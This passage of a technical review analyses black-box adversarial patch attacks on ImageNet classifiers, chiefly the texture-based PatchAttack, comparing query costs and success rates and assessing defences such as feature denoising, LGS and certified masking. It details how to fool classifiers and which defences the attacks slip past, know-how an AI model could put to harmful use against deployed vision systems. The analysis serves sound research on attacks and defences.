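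Ten queries for a target label is far fewer than TPA's thousands, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because Diehl and colleagues set no limit on how much of the picture a cut-out could cover. They expected the later refinement to make the change faint. A cut-out can also contain a recognisable object, and they themselves argue that a picture that visibly shows both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial just because the classifier labels it "dog". Dictionary textures are less open to this objection, since the synthesis breaks up the object's overall form.

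Still, it is unclear whether the dictionary needs synthesised textures. An agent could crop its patches from 30 real photos of the target class, which would take no optimisation, but Yang and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

### Whether the attacker needs the victim's training data

Yang and colleagues built the dictionary from ImageNet's training photos, using a VGG19 trained on the same photos, and then attacked other networks that were also trained on them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, object that an attacker can rarely get a black-box model's training data. Mahmood and Rathbun likewise say the attack requires either ready-made textures or a network trained on the target dataset. Yang and colleagues' experiments therefore show that the textures work against other architectures, but not whether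 they work against a model trained on different data.

The objection seems weaker against the method than against the experiments. The method needs a trained network and photos of the target class, but these don't have to be the victim's own photos, and pictures of a class like lionfish are easy to find. Diehl and colleagues took their cut-outs from ImageNet's validation photos, which classifiers don't normally train on, and still found a starting point every time. Only the Grad-CAM step needs a network that knows the target class, and an attacker could replace that step by cropping the photos by hand.

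Jiang and colleagues use this approach for video. They fill their patches with frames from a single video of the target class, arguing that one such video is easier to get than a training set and contains clearer evidence for the class. They report that their attack succeeded on every video they tried.

The objection is stronger where photos of the target class are scarce, as with a private product catalogue or a rare medical condition. Texture may also be the wrong thing to put in a dictionary there. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests outside everyday photos, models for medical images depended more on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images lost a good deal of accuracy without fine texture. A texture dictionary would probably suit satellite and aerial models better, and photos of fields and housing estates from above are easy to find.

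## Textured patches on ImageNet: the Texture-based Patch Attack

The Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA) keeps MPA's learning rule, but the agent places square patches of one fixed size, cropped from the textures in the dictionary, instead of choosing the corners of three plain rectangles. It adds the patches one at a time until the victim model makes the intended error.

### Five choices per patch

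For each patch, the agent draws five numbers one after another, (u, v, i, s, t). The pair (u, v) is the patch's position on the image, i is the index of one of the target class's 30 textures, and (s, t) is the position in that texture where the attacker cuts out the patch. As in MPA, a single reward trains all the choices.

As before, a 4% patch fits in 32,400 places on a 224 × 224 picture. Yang and colleagues do not state how large the texture images are. If they are the same size as the pictures, the crop also has 32,400 possible positions, and a single patch has

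32,400 × 30 × 32,400 ≈ 31 billion

options. Textures of 128 × 128 pixels would leave about 7 billion. Even then, an attacker with 10,000 queries could try only about one option in 700,000.

However, most of these options are nearly identical. Moving a patch by one pixel should hardly change the scores, and two crops from the same texture tend to look alike because the synthesis spreads a pattern over the whole image. If we count only positions 20 pixels apart and crops that don't overlap, there are 81 positions, 16 crops and 30 textures, or about 39,000 options. This crude count makes it less surprising that an attack can succeed after a thousand queries.

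The count is for attacks with a target class. Yang and colleagues define i as an index into the textures of that class but don't explain which class supplies the textures in a non-targeted attack. If the agent could draw from all 1,000 classes, it would have 30,000 textures to choose from and 31 trillion options per patch.

### Why the area penalty disappears

MPA's reward included a penalty for covered area because its agent could choose the size of its rectangles. In TPA the attacker fixes the patch size in advance, so the reward keeps only the logarithm of a score. Unless a patch overlaps an earlier one, every patch of a given size covers the same number of new pixels, so a penalty would lower every reward by the same amount and subtracting the baseline would cancel it. Dropping the penalty also removes the constant σ and the risk that the agent settles on a rectangle too small to fool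 the victim.

The disadvantage is that the covered area can only grow in steps. An attack with 4% patches covers at least 4% of the picture, even if a 1% patch in the right place would have been enough. In return, the covered area has a firm upper limit, unlike in MPA and HPA. Four 4% patches can never cover more than 16% of the picture.

### One agent after another

Yang and colleagues train a new agent for every patch. If the first agent's patch doesn't cause the intended error, the patch stays on the image and a new agent searches for the best place to add another. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches the maximum number of patches.

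Suppose the picture shows a dog and the target is "lionfish". The victim initially gives "dog" a score of 0.9 and "lionfish" a score of one in a million, so the reward is ln 0.000001 = −13.8. The first agent finds a spot in the background where a piece of lionfish texture raises the target's score to 0.01, for a reward of −4.6. The victim still labels the picture "dog". A new agent starts from the altered picture and finds a second patch that raises "lionfish" to 0.5, for a reward of −0.7. The attack has succeeded with two patches that cover about 8% of the picture.

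Placing the patches one by one makes the search much smaller. A single agent placing four patches at once would have to search (31 billion)^4, or about 10^42, combinations, while four agents in sequence each search 31 billion options. But the agents can't plan together, so the first gets no credit for a patch that helps only in combination with a later one, such as a patch that covers the dog's face and so makes a lionfish texture elsewhere more effective. A joint search might need less patch area on some pictures, if it could find such combinations within the query limit.

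Yang and colleagues describe a search that repeats drawing, pasting and querying until the victim model makes the intended error. An agent also stops when its reward levels off, as in MPA, and the limits of 10,000 and 50,000 queries per picture still apply.

### Whether the agent sees the picture

In their formulas, Yang and colleagues make the agent's probabilities depend on its earlier choices, the victim model and the picture. The agent probably can't use the picture to locate the dog, although the formulas, taken literally, would allow it.

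The best evidence comes from *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which describes an attack that fools video classifiers by placing scrolling text comments over a clip. The paper describes its agent as similar to PatchAttack's and lists the agent's inputs. The first input is the number 0, and each later input is the agent's own previous choice, so the network receives no part of the video.

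If TPA's agent works the same way, it learns about the picture only through rewards. It starts each search with no information about where the object is, so it needs queries to learn that a patch on the dog's head works better than one on the carpet. It also carries nothing over from one picture to the next, because each picture gets new agents. This would help explain why a targeted attack takes thousands of queries even though a person could guess some good positions at a glance.

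### Results for any wrong label

Yang and colleagues tested the non-targeted attack on four networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They left out VGG19 because they had used it to build the dictionary. They tried up to four patches that each covered 4% of a picture and up to eight that each covered 2%, so the patches could cover at most 16% in either setting.

| Victim model | Accuracy before | After, 4% patches | Area | Queries | After, 2% patches | Area | Queries |
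|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.8% | 0.3% | 5.06% | 1,137 | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.1% | 0.5% | 5.13% | 1,195 | 0.3% | 3.13% | 1,001 |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.2% | 0.7% | 5.21% | 1,280 | 0.5% | 3.25% | 1,088 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8% | 0.3% | 4.63% | 862 | 0.3% | 2.74% | 756 |

The attack made each network misclassify between 99.1% and 99.6% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The networks differed little, although MobileNet-V2, the least accurate of the four, was also the easiest to fool. The attack needed about a quarter fewer queries on it than on ResNet50.

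On the same networks, MPA used roughly ten times as many queries as TPA with 2% patches. Much of that gap may come from the different stopping rules, since TPA has no rectangles to shrink and can stop as soon as the network gives a wrong label.

Coloured MPA beat TPA in a few results, although Yang and colleagues call TPA the best attack on every measure. Coloured MPA left no picture correctly classified on any of the four networks, while TPA left between three and seven in a thousand. On MobileNet-V2, coloured MPA also covered less of the picture (4.11%) than TPA did with 4% patches. These exceptions are small, and TPA's 2% patches covered less than MPA on every network.

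The averages may also slightly understate how many queries TPA needs. They apparently cover all 1,000 pictures, including the 272 that ResNet50 misclassified before any attack. If those pictures needed no queries, the average for the other 728 would be 983 / 0.728, or about 1,350. The true average for pictures that need an attack probably lies between 983 and 1,350.

In the table, the 2% patches took fewer queries than the 4% patches on all four networks, and also less area. This looks odd because larger patches should need fewer queries. The targeted results suggest why.

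### Results for a chosen label

The targeted attack allowed up to ten patches per picture. The table lists the success rates that Yang and colleagues report for ResNet50, the areas and query counts, and two derived figures. The approximate number of patches per picture is the average area divided by the size of one patch, ignoring overlap. The number of queries per patch is the query count divided by that result.

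| Patch size | Success rate | Average area | Average queries | Patches per picture | Queries per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 | 3.9 | 4,030 |
| 4% | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 | 2.5 | 3,470 |
| 10% | 100.0% | 15.36% | 3,747 | 1.5 | 2,440 |

The other three networks gave almost the same results. Success rates with 2% patches ranged from 97.1% to 98.5%, and 10% patches hit the target every time on all four networks.

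These results are far better than those from plain patches. TPA's 10% patches covered less of the picture than coloured MPA did and always hit the target. This is strong evidence that MPA failed because it lacked the right content rather than space.

When the patches are larger, the attack needs fewer of them and uses fewer queries on each. The way the attack divides its budget explains the drop in queries per patch better than the idea that agents learn faster with larger patches.

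On ResNet50, reducing the patch size from 10% to 4% adds about 0.96 patches and 4,896 queries per image, or 5,100 queries for each additional patch. Reducing it from 4% to 2% adds about 1.41 patches and 7,085 queries, or 5,000 for each additional patch. The same calculation on the other three networks gives between 4,960 and 5,230. These figures are close to the 5,000 queries each patch would get if the 50,000-query limit were split evenly among ten patches.

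The simplest explanation is that an agent whose patch doesn't complete the attack nearly always uses up its full share of 5,000 queries, and that only the last agent stops early. The average number of queries is then roughly

5,000 × (patches − 1) + the cost of the last patch.

On ResNet50 this leaves between 1,070 and 1,230 queries for the last patch, whatever its size. This part of the estimate is sensitive to the exact number of patches. If patches overlap, or are slightly smaller than their nominal size, the attack places more of them than estimated from the area, and the last one may take only a few hundred queries.

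This explains the falling number of queries per patch. When an attack uses 3.9 patches on average, most agents use their full share of queries, but when it uses 1.5, most succeed early. With 2% patches, about 14,500 of the 15,728 queries went into patches that didn't yet produce the target label. These queries still helped, because later patches built on earlier ones, but the rule that stops an agent when its reward levels off seems to have saved very few queries.

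An even split of the 10,000 queries would also explain the odd result in the non-targeted test. The attack allowed eight 2% patches, so each would have had a share of 1,250 queries, compared with 2,500 for a 4% patch. An unsuccessful 2% patch would therefore have used half as many queries. In the targeted test, all three sizes had the same share, and the larger patches used fewer queries.

The query counts depend on each patch's share of queries as well as on how hard the victim is to fool. A share of 2,500 queries instead of 5,000 would probably have lowered the targeted average considerably, but the patches would have been somewhat worse placed, and the attack might have needed more of them. Yang and colleagues did not vary the share separately from the number of patches, so the best balance is unclear.

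Large patches suit an attacker with a tight query limit. If each patch gets 5,000 queries, a limit of 10,000 per picture allows two patches. Two patches that each cover 2% of the picture would rarely be enough, since the average picture needs about four. Two 10% patches would probably be enough for about 70% of pictures or more, because the average at that size is 1.5 patches, which would be unlikely if many pictures needed three. But two patches of that size hide up to a fifth of the picture.

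Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that PatchAttack succeeds more than 99% of the time while changing 3% of the image for non-targeted attacks and 10% for targeted ones. The non-targeted figure is for patches that each cover 2% of the image, and the targeted figure is for 4% patches. With 2% patches, the targeted attack covers less than 8% of the image, but its success rate falls below 99% and it needs nearly twice as many queries.

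### The same dictionary without the agent

TPA differs from the older attacks in both its patches and its search, so its results don't show which of the two matters more. The most informative experiment for this question is in an appendix. Yang and colleagues gave the Hastings sampler the same search space as TPA, with the same dictionary and the same 4% patches, and ran it on ResNet50. Together with the results for plain coloured patches, this gives all four combinations of patch and search for the targeted attack:

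| Patches | Search | Success rate | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, coloured | Hastings (HPA) | 24.8% | 69.63% | 50,000 |
| Plain, coloured | Agent (MPA) | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Textured, 4% | Hastings | 99.8% | 10.89% | 14,345 |
| Textured, 4% | Agent (TPA) | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |

Replacing plain patches with textured ones raised the success rate by about 75 percentage points with either search method. Replacing the sampler with the agent changed it by about one point for plain patches and 0.1 points for textured ones. Targeted patch attacks apparently work because of what is in the patches, and with the texture dictionary even a simple sampler succeeds almost every time.

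The non-targeted results are similar. With textured patches, the Hastings sampler lowered ResNet50's accuracy to 1.1% and covered 5.42% of the image. TPA lowered it to 0.3% and covered 5.06%. With plain coloured patches, the sampler had covered 16.88%.

The experiment measures the effect of the whole search space, not of the textures alone. The textured attacks also used squares of fixed size, allowed up to ten patches instead of three, and placed them one after another. Any of these changes could help a sampler. The comparison did not include ten plain squares placed in the same way, which would have isolated the effect of texture. But fixed squares alone seem unlikely to explain the jump in targeted success, since plain patches did poorly with three different search methods.

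The agent also contributes less when the patches come from the dictionary. With plain patches, the agent covered far less of the picture than the sampler did. With textured patches of fixed size, the two differ by less than one percentage point in both tests. Most of the agent's advantage in MPA therefore probably came from finding small rectangles in a space of at least 10^28 combinations. In TPA the attacker has already chosen the size, and each search has only five dimensions, so the agent has much less to improve.

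### How much the agent saves

In the non-targeted test, TPA needed 1,137 queries on average, about a third of the sampler's 3,522. In the targeted test, it needed 8,643, about 40% fewer than the sampler's 14,345. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs far fewer queries than sampling and is comparable in accuracy and area.

But the two methods may have stopped differently. HPA always used its whole budget with plain patches, and the query counts suggest that the sampler did the same here for each patch.

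The non-targeted test averages 3,522.5 queries per picture, the only query count in the paper's tables that isn't a whole number. Over 1,000 pictures, that comes to 3,522,500 queries, or exactly 1,409 patches at 2,500 queries each. The targeted average of 14,345 gives exactly 2,869 patches at 5,000 queries each. These per-patch counts are what an even split of the query limits would give, with 10,000 queries for four patches and 50,000 for ten.

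The reported areas are also consistent with the average patch counts. Without overlap, 1.41 patches of 4% each would cover 5.6% of the picture, and the reported area is 5.42%. For the targeted attack, 2.87 patches would cover 11.5%, and the reported area is 10.89%. Both reported areas are slightly lower, possibly because some patches overlap or are a little smaller than 4%.

If this reading is right, the sampler used its full share of queries on every patch, including the last, even if it had found a successful placement after 50. TPA stopped its last agent early. The comparison would then reflect both how well each method searches and when it stops.

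Better placement accounts for an estimated fifth of the queries TPA saved in the targeted test and a tenth in the non-targeted test. In the targeted test, TPA covered 0.92 percentage points less of the picture than the sampler, which is about 0.23 fewer patches per picture. At 5,000 queries per patch, that is about 1,150 of the 5,700 queries saved. In the non-targeted test, TPA placed about 0.09 fewer patches, which accounts for about 225 of the 2,385 queries saved.

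The rest of the saving comes from the last patch, where TPA stopped early and the sampler didn't. Some of it may be due to learning, because the agent may reach its first success sooner than the sampler would. The experiment can't settle this, since the sampler's count doesn't show when its first success came. Stopping early only on the last patch would also explain why the relative saving was smaller in the targeted test. A targeted attack places more patches that don't complete the attack, and both methods use their full share on those patches.

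The small number of updates is another reason to doubt that learning accounts for most of the saving. Chen, Wei and colleagues draw 500 placements for every update of their video agent. Yang and colleagues don't report how many placements TPA draws per update, but if the number is similar, an agent gets only ten updates from a share of 5,000 queries. If the last patch takes 1,200 queries or fewer, its agent would have had at most two updates. Many of the successful placements would then have come from a policy still close to its random starting point, which is nearly the same as plain sampling.

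The agent has some advantages over the sampler. In the non-targeted test, it left three pictures in a thousand correctly classified, compared with eleven for the sampler, and it needed slightly less area in both tests. It also handles the choice of texture more naturally. The sampler's small random steps suit positions, since nearby positions give similar scores. But the textures are numbered arbitrarily, so texture 7 needn't look any more like texture 8 than like texture 25. The agent gives each texture its own probability, so the numbering doesn't affect its choice.

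A fair test would let the sampler stop at its first success, as TPA does, and then compare the number of queries each method used. This would require only a small change to the existing experiment. *Sparse-RS* compares TPA with a random search that stops as soon as it succeeds, but that search generates its own pixels instead of using textures from the dictionary, so it tests a different combination of patches and search.

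## Textured patches against defended classifiers

The victim models in the tests so far had no defenses. Yang and colleagues also attacked three defended models with the same query limits. Denoise-ResNet152 has extra layers and training meant to resist faint changes to the whole image. The Shape-Network is a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with misleading textures. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50 combined with Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), a filter against patches. The table shows TPA's targeted results.

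| Defended victim | Patch size | Success rate | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise-ResNet152 | 2% | 84.0% | 9.73% | 22,196 |
| Denoise-ResNet152 | 4% | 94.6% | 13.40% | 13,932 |
| Denoise-ResNet152 | 10% | 99.3% | 20.90% | 6,920 |
| Shape-Network | 2% | 96.3% | 8.36% | 17,443 |
| Shape-Network | 4% | 100.0% | 10.31% | 9,229 |
| Shape-Network | 10% | 100.0% | 15.52% | 3,822 |
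| ResNet50 with LGS | 4% | 97.5% | 13.25% | not reported |

For comparison, 4% patches made an undefended ResNet50 predict the target class on 99.7% of pictures, with 9.97% of the picture covered and 8,643 queries.

### Feature denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that a faint change to an image grows as it passes through a network. By the middle layers, channels respond strongly in parts of the picture that contain nothing relevant. They added blocks that smooth these responses. The best version computes, for each position i, a weighted average over all positions j:

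y_i = (1/C) · Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j,

where x_j is the list of channel responses at position j, f is larger when two positions respond alike, and C makes the weights add up to 1. The block passes this average through a small learned layer and adds it to the original responses, which lets the network keep details that the averaging would remove.

The ResNet-152 was trained only on adversarial examples, in which an attacker with access to the network's gradients had changed each pixel by up to 16 levels on a 256-level scale. It kept 55.7% accuracy under a 10-step white-box attack with the same pixel limit, and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 65.3%, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training.

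A patch can change its pixels by the full 256 steps, which the defence's training never covered. On Yang and colleagues' pictures, TPA lowered the network's accuracy from 61.6% to 1.6% with 4% patches and to 1.3% with 2% patches, using fewer than 1,000 queries on average. They contrast this with the white-box attack, which leaves far more pictures correctly classified but may not change any pixel by more than 16 steps. The contrast therefore shows only that the defence doesn't extend to patches.

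(Their table labels the 2% row "TPA_N8_10%", which would mean up to eight patches of 10% each. The average area in that row is 2.91%. One 10% patch on each picture that the attack flipped would already average 6%, so the label must be a slip for 2%. The Shape-Network table repeats it.)

The defence does make the targeted attack harder. With 4% patches, TPA covered about a third more of the picture than on undefended ResNet50 and used about 60% more queries. If the averages include failed attacks, and each of those used all 50,000 queries, the failures account for about half of the extra queries. The defended network's greater depth may also explain part of the difference, but Yang and colleagues didn't attack an undefended ResNet-152 to check.

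### Why tiny plain rectangles were enough

MPA's plain rectangles did better against this defence than against any undefended network. They reduced accuracy to 0% while covering 0.48% of the picture, about the area of a 16-pixel-wide square. On ResNet50 they had needed 5.41%. TPA couldn't cover so small an area because its patch size was fixed, but that doesn't explain why so little area was enough for MPA.

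Yang and colleagues offer no explanation, but the most likely one is that the network is less sure of its answers. If it gives the true class a score of 0.3 and the runner-up 0.2, a small disturbance can change the label. MPA's reward also favours small rectangles in this case. Lowering y from 0.3 to zero raises ln(1 − y) by only 0.36, which at σ² = 4,000 offsets the penalty for 1,400 pixels. If y starts at 0.999, the possible gain is 6.9, which offsets the penalty for 27,600 pixels, more than half the picture.

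The network may also be more sensitive to plain colour. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that a ResNet trained on adversarial examples has more channels that detect colours and textures, and fewer that detect objects and parts, than an ordinary one. This would fit the targeted results, where coloured rectangles reached the target on 38.3% of pictures, compared with 25% to 28% on the undefended networks, and covered less than half as much area.

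The denoising blocks could also contribute. The average they compute at each position draws on the whole picture, so a rectangle that causes extreme responses could affect distant positions. Xie and colleagues also trained a ResNet-152 on adversarial examples without the blocks, and attacking that network with MPA would show whether the blocks matter here. Yang and colleagues didn't run this test.

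### Training on shape

A network that ignores texture should be hard to fool with textured patches. To train one, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting. Objects keep their shape but lose their original texture, so texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures followed shape in 81% of the decisions that matched either shape or texture, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet.

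The Shape-Network, which Yang and colleagues considered the best potential defence against TPA, made almost no difference. The targeted attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of pictures, and the non-targeted attack left 0.5% of pictures correctly classified with 4% patches and 0.2% with 2% patches. Patch areas and query counts were also close to those on ResNet50.

The implications for shape training depend on which network they attacked, because Geirhos and colleagues trained several. The table combines their reported accuracies with shape-preference measurements from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

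| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Decisions that follow shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| Stylized | 60.2% | 81.4% |
| Both | 74.6% | 34.7% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 20.5% |

Only the network trained exclusively on stylized pictures prefers shape. Geirhos and colleagues' Shape-ResNet follows texture about as much as an ordinary ResNet-50. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* likewise reports that, after further training on ordinary pictures, the shape-following network goes back to following texture, in 79.7% of its decisions.

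Yang and colleagues' table gives the Shape-Network an accuracy of 73.7% before the attack. Their text gives 77.7%, which is probably a typo. Both numbers are far too high for the network trained only on stylized pictures. The table's number fits Shape-ResNet best, because their other networks also scored three to four points below their published accuracies. ResNet50 got 72.8% instead of 76.1%, and the denoising network got 61.6% instead of 65.3%.

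So TPA probably attacked a network that still preferred texture. The result is evidence against using Shape-ResNet as a defence, but it is little evidence about whether training on shape can remove a network's reliance on texture. It also doesn't show how the network with an 81% shape preference would have done.

That network would probably be harder to fool, though not immune. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* reports that it too has more channels for colours and textures than an ordinary ResNet, so a strong enough texture might still determine the label. The dictionary's patches may also carry some of the local shape that Burgert and colleagues consider decisive, and repainting doesn't reliably remove that shape.

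### Smoothing out noisy regions

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built their filter specifically for patches. The patches of the time looked like noise, with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. LGS measures how quickly the picture changes at each pixel and rescales the result to a number g between 0 and 1. It then divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and sets g to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less. Finally it multiplies each pixel by

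1 − λg,

with λ up to 2.3, and never lets the factor drop below zero. At λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and one with g above 0.43 turns black.

LGS worked very well against noise patches. A patch covering about 4% of the picture lowered the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 to 0.8%, and LGS raised it to 69.4%. On pictures without a patch, LGS lowered accuracy modestly, from 75.6% to 71.1%.

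LGS barely lowered TPA's success rate, but the average patched area rose from 9.97% to 13.25% of the picture, or about 0.8 more patches per picture. Yang and colleagues report no query count. If an extra patch takes about 5,000 queries, as it seems to on undefended networks, LGS added roughly 4,000 queries per picture, slightly fewer than feature denoising did.

The dictionary's textures imitate photos of real objects, so many are probably smoother than the noise that the LGS filter targets. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the agent's queries went through the filter. If they did, the agent could also learn which textures get through it. A stricter filter would catch more of the textures, but it would also darken real fur and leaves.

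### Certified defences and the number of patches

All three defences date from 2018. Much work since then has gone into certified defences, which come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the output. The proof covers TPA if its patches stay within those limits.

PatchCleanser is the usual point of comparison. The defender fixes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks such that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is, leaving only pixels from the original picture visible. The defender doesn't know which mask does this, so PatchCleanser classifies a copy of the picture under each one. If the labels disagree, it applies a second round of masks to each copy whose label differs from the majority. If one of these copies keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. If the classifier labels the original picture correctly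 under every pair of masks, no single patch within the size limit can change the final answer.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the picture. On those pictures, TPA can't succeed with a single square patch of that size, however many queries it makes. The guarantee requires a classifier that still recognizes pictures when parts of them are masked. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures against a 2.4% patch with two normally trained networks. Training on masked pictures raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%.

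*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks that covers every possible patch position six times. Lyu, Lin and colleagues report certifying 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% of ImageNet pictures against one rectangular patch covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, respectively. When the classifier's predictions on the masked copies disagree, the method returns a class that appears exactly six times. Covering the patch six times doesn't by itself stop it from producing some wrong class six times in the other copies, so this guarantee may be weaker than PatchCleanser's.

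Both defences assume one patch. For two patches, a defence of PatchCleanser's kind needs the label to survive every combination of four masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, measured how often this happens. Their defence is also for one patch, but its strictest certificate uses the same four-mask condition:

| Patches on a 224 × 224 picture | Total area | ImageNet pictures that meet the condition |
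|---|---|---|
| Two of 16 × 16 pixels | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| Two of 32 × 32 pixels | 4.1% | 15.6% |

They add that two earlier defences certify no picture at all against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels, which together cover 9.2%.

TPA's targeted attacks on ResNet50 used on average about four 2% patches, two or three 4% patches, or one or two 10% patches. Most of these attacks therefore fall outside these guarantees in patch number, size or both. Non-targeted attacks often need only one patch, and a certificate set for a 45-pixel square would stop some of those, but the attacker can add another patch. A single larger mask would not work against two patches in opposite corners, because a mask that hid both would hide the whole picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) identifies the fixed patch size and number as a general limitation of certified defences.

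An attack that falls outside a defense's guarantee may still fail. Certified detection, which only raises an alarm, is one example. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes HiCert, a detector that makes copies of the picture, each masked at a different position, and warns if any copy's label changes or its confidence is low. Its guarantee assumes one square patch. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the certified accuracy is 0.1 points below the ordinary accuracy.

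HiCert might detect TPA even when TPA uses several patches. TPA adds a patch only when the earlier ones have failed, so hiding the last patch should usually remove the target label and trigger the alarm. An attacker who knew this could keep adding patches until the label remained when any one of them was hidden, though this would take more area and queries. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and it would be easy to test directly.

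### Detectors without a guarantee

Other defences look for suspicious regions but give no proof of robustness. *SpaNN* (2025) points out that most patch defences assume a single patch per object or per image. Its detector examines the classifier's saliency at a range of thresholds, and it reports at least 96.64% detection accuracy in image classification for any number of patches. Its scope therefore includes attacks with several TPA patches, but that accuracy may not hold for textures from a dictionary.

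*IAP* (2025) describes patches designed to be hard to see. In about 70% of its samples, the region with the classifier's highest attention did not overlap the patch, and the attack got past all six defences it was tested against on ResNet-50. TPA's patches are not designed to be hidden, so they should be easier to detect.

*PatchBlock* (2026) instead treats patches as statistical outliers and suppresses them. Its tests used Brown and colleagues' universal patch and AdvYOLO, an attack on object detectors. Dictionary textures share many statistics with ordinary photos, so they may stand out less, as they seem to have done with LGS. *DisPatch* (2025) regenerates the whole picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and replaces the regions it identifies as adversarial. This procedure has no obvious limit on the number of patches, but *DisPatch* defends object detectors, not classifiers.

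TPA poses a further difficulty for detectors that learn from examples because it makes new patches for every picture. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) separates tests on patches that were in the training set from tests on new ones. Only the tests on new patches are very informative about TPA, unless the defender trains on crops from a similar dictionary, which a defender could build as easily as the attacker.

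## A re-test with one small patch: random search against the learned policy

PatchAttack's experiments don't show how much searching the agent saves, because TPA and the Hastings sampler probably stopped at different points. *Sparse-RS*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, compares TPA with its own attack, Patch-RS, on the same pictures and with the same query limits. Patch-RS is a random search that stops at its first success and uses no agent, texture dictionary or surrogate model. Each attack could place only one patch per picture, and TPA failed on more than half of the pictures.

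### One change per query

Patch-RS lowers a loss L, which the attacker computes from the victim model's scores. For a non-targeted attack the loss is

L = f_y − max f_r,

where f_y is the true class's score before softmax and the maximum runs over all other classes. L is positive while the victim still gives the right label and turns negative when another class overtakes it. TPA's reward ln(1 − y) has no such threshold. For a targeted attack the loss equals −ln y′, which is TPA's reward with the sign reversed, so there the two attacks optimise the same number and differ only in their patches and their search.

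The non-targeted search goes as follows:

1. The attacker paints 1,000 squares of random size and position onto a black patch. Each square has one of eight colours, with red, green and blue either off or at full strength.
2. The attacker pastes the patch onto the picture, queries the victim and computes L.
3. For the next four queries, the attacker repaints one random square inside the patch, again in one of the eight colours. On the fifth, the attacker shifts the whole patch instead.
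4. After each query, the attacker keeps the change if L fell and undoes it otherwise.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

Suppose that with the starting patch the victim gives "dog" a score of 9.0 and "wolf", the runner-up, 6.0, so L is 3.0. Repainting a corner of the patch red changes the scores to 8.8 and 6.1. L falls to 2.7, so the search keeps the red corner. Shifting the patch onto the sofa then gives 9.1 and 5.9, which would raise L to 3.2, so the search moves the patch back.

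The changes shrink as the search goes on. In a 20 × 20 patch, the repainted squares are about 13 pixels wide at first, about 4 pixels after 200 queries, and a single pixel after 4,000. The largest possible shift falls steadily from 168 pixels, three quarters of the picture's width, to zero. Near the end, Patch-RS changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time.

TPA updates its policy much less often. Its creators advised Croce and colleagues to draw 400 placements per update and make 25 updates, which uses the full limit of 10,000 queries. If each 4% patch had 2,500 queries in PatchAttack's own non-targeted test, as its query counts suggest, an agent with these settings would have made only six updates. This supports the suspicion that many of TPA's successful placements came from a policy that had learned very little.

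### Results with one patch

Croce and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images on two classifiers, a VGG and a ResNet, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They also ran LOAP, which optimizes the patch's pixels by gradient descent and moves the patch in steps of five pixels. LOAP normally needs the victim model's weights, so they made a second version that estimates the gradient from queries.

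| Test | Attack | VGG: success | VGG: mean queries | ResNet: success | ResNet: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted, 20 × 20 pixels, 10,000 queries | TPA | 46.1% | 6,085 | 49.0% | 5,722 |
| | LOAP, estimated gradient | 55.1% | 5,879 | 40.6% | 6,870 |
| | Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 | 79.5% | 2,808 |
| | LOAP, white-box | 98.3% | – | 82.2% | – |
| Targeted, 40 × 40 pixels, 50,000 queries | TPA | 5.1% | 29,934 | 6.0% | 31,690 |
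| | LOAP, estimated gradient | 23.9% | 44,134 | 18.4% | 45,370 |
| | Patch-RS | 72.7% | 22,912 | 55.6% | 30,290 |
| | LOAP, white-box | 99.4% | – | 94.8% | – |

In the non-targeted test, Patch-RS succeeded far more often than TPA and used less than half as many queries. Its median was 429 queries on VGG and 438 on ResNet, so it had succeeded on nearly half of the pictures by the time a TPA agent finished its first batch of 400 queries. On ResNet, it came within three percentage points of the white-box attack's success rate.

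The details of Patch-RS explain little of its lead over TPA. When Croce and colleagues kept the location search but replaced the repainting rule with each of two existing attacks, the success rates on VGG were 82.6% and 85.6%. Even a version that spent nine of every ten queries on moving the patch reached 76.8%.

### How TPA can score both 99% and 46%

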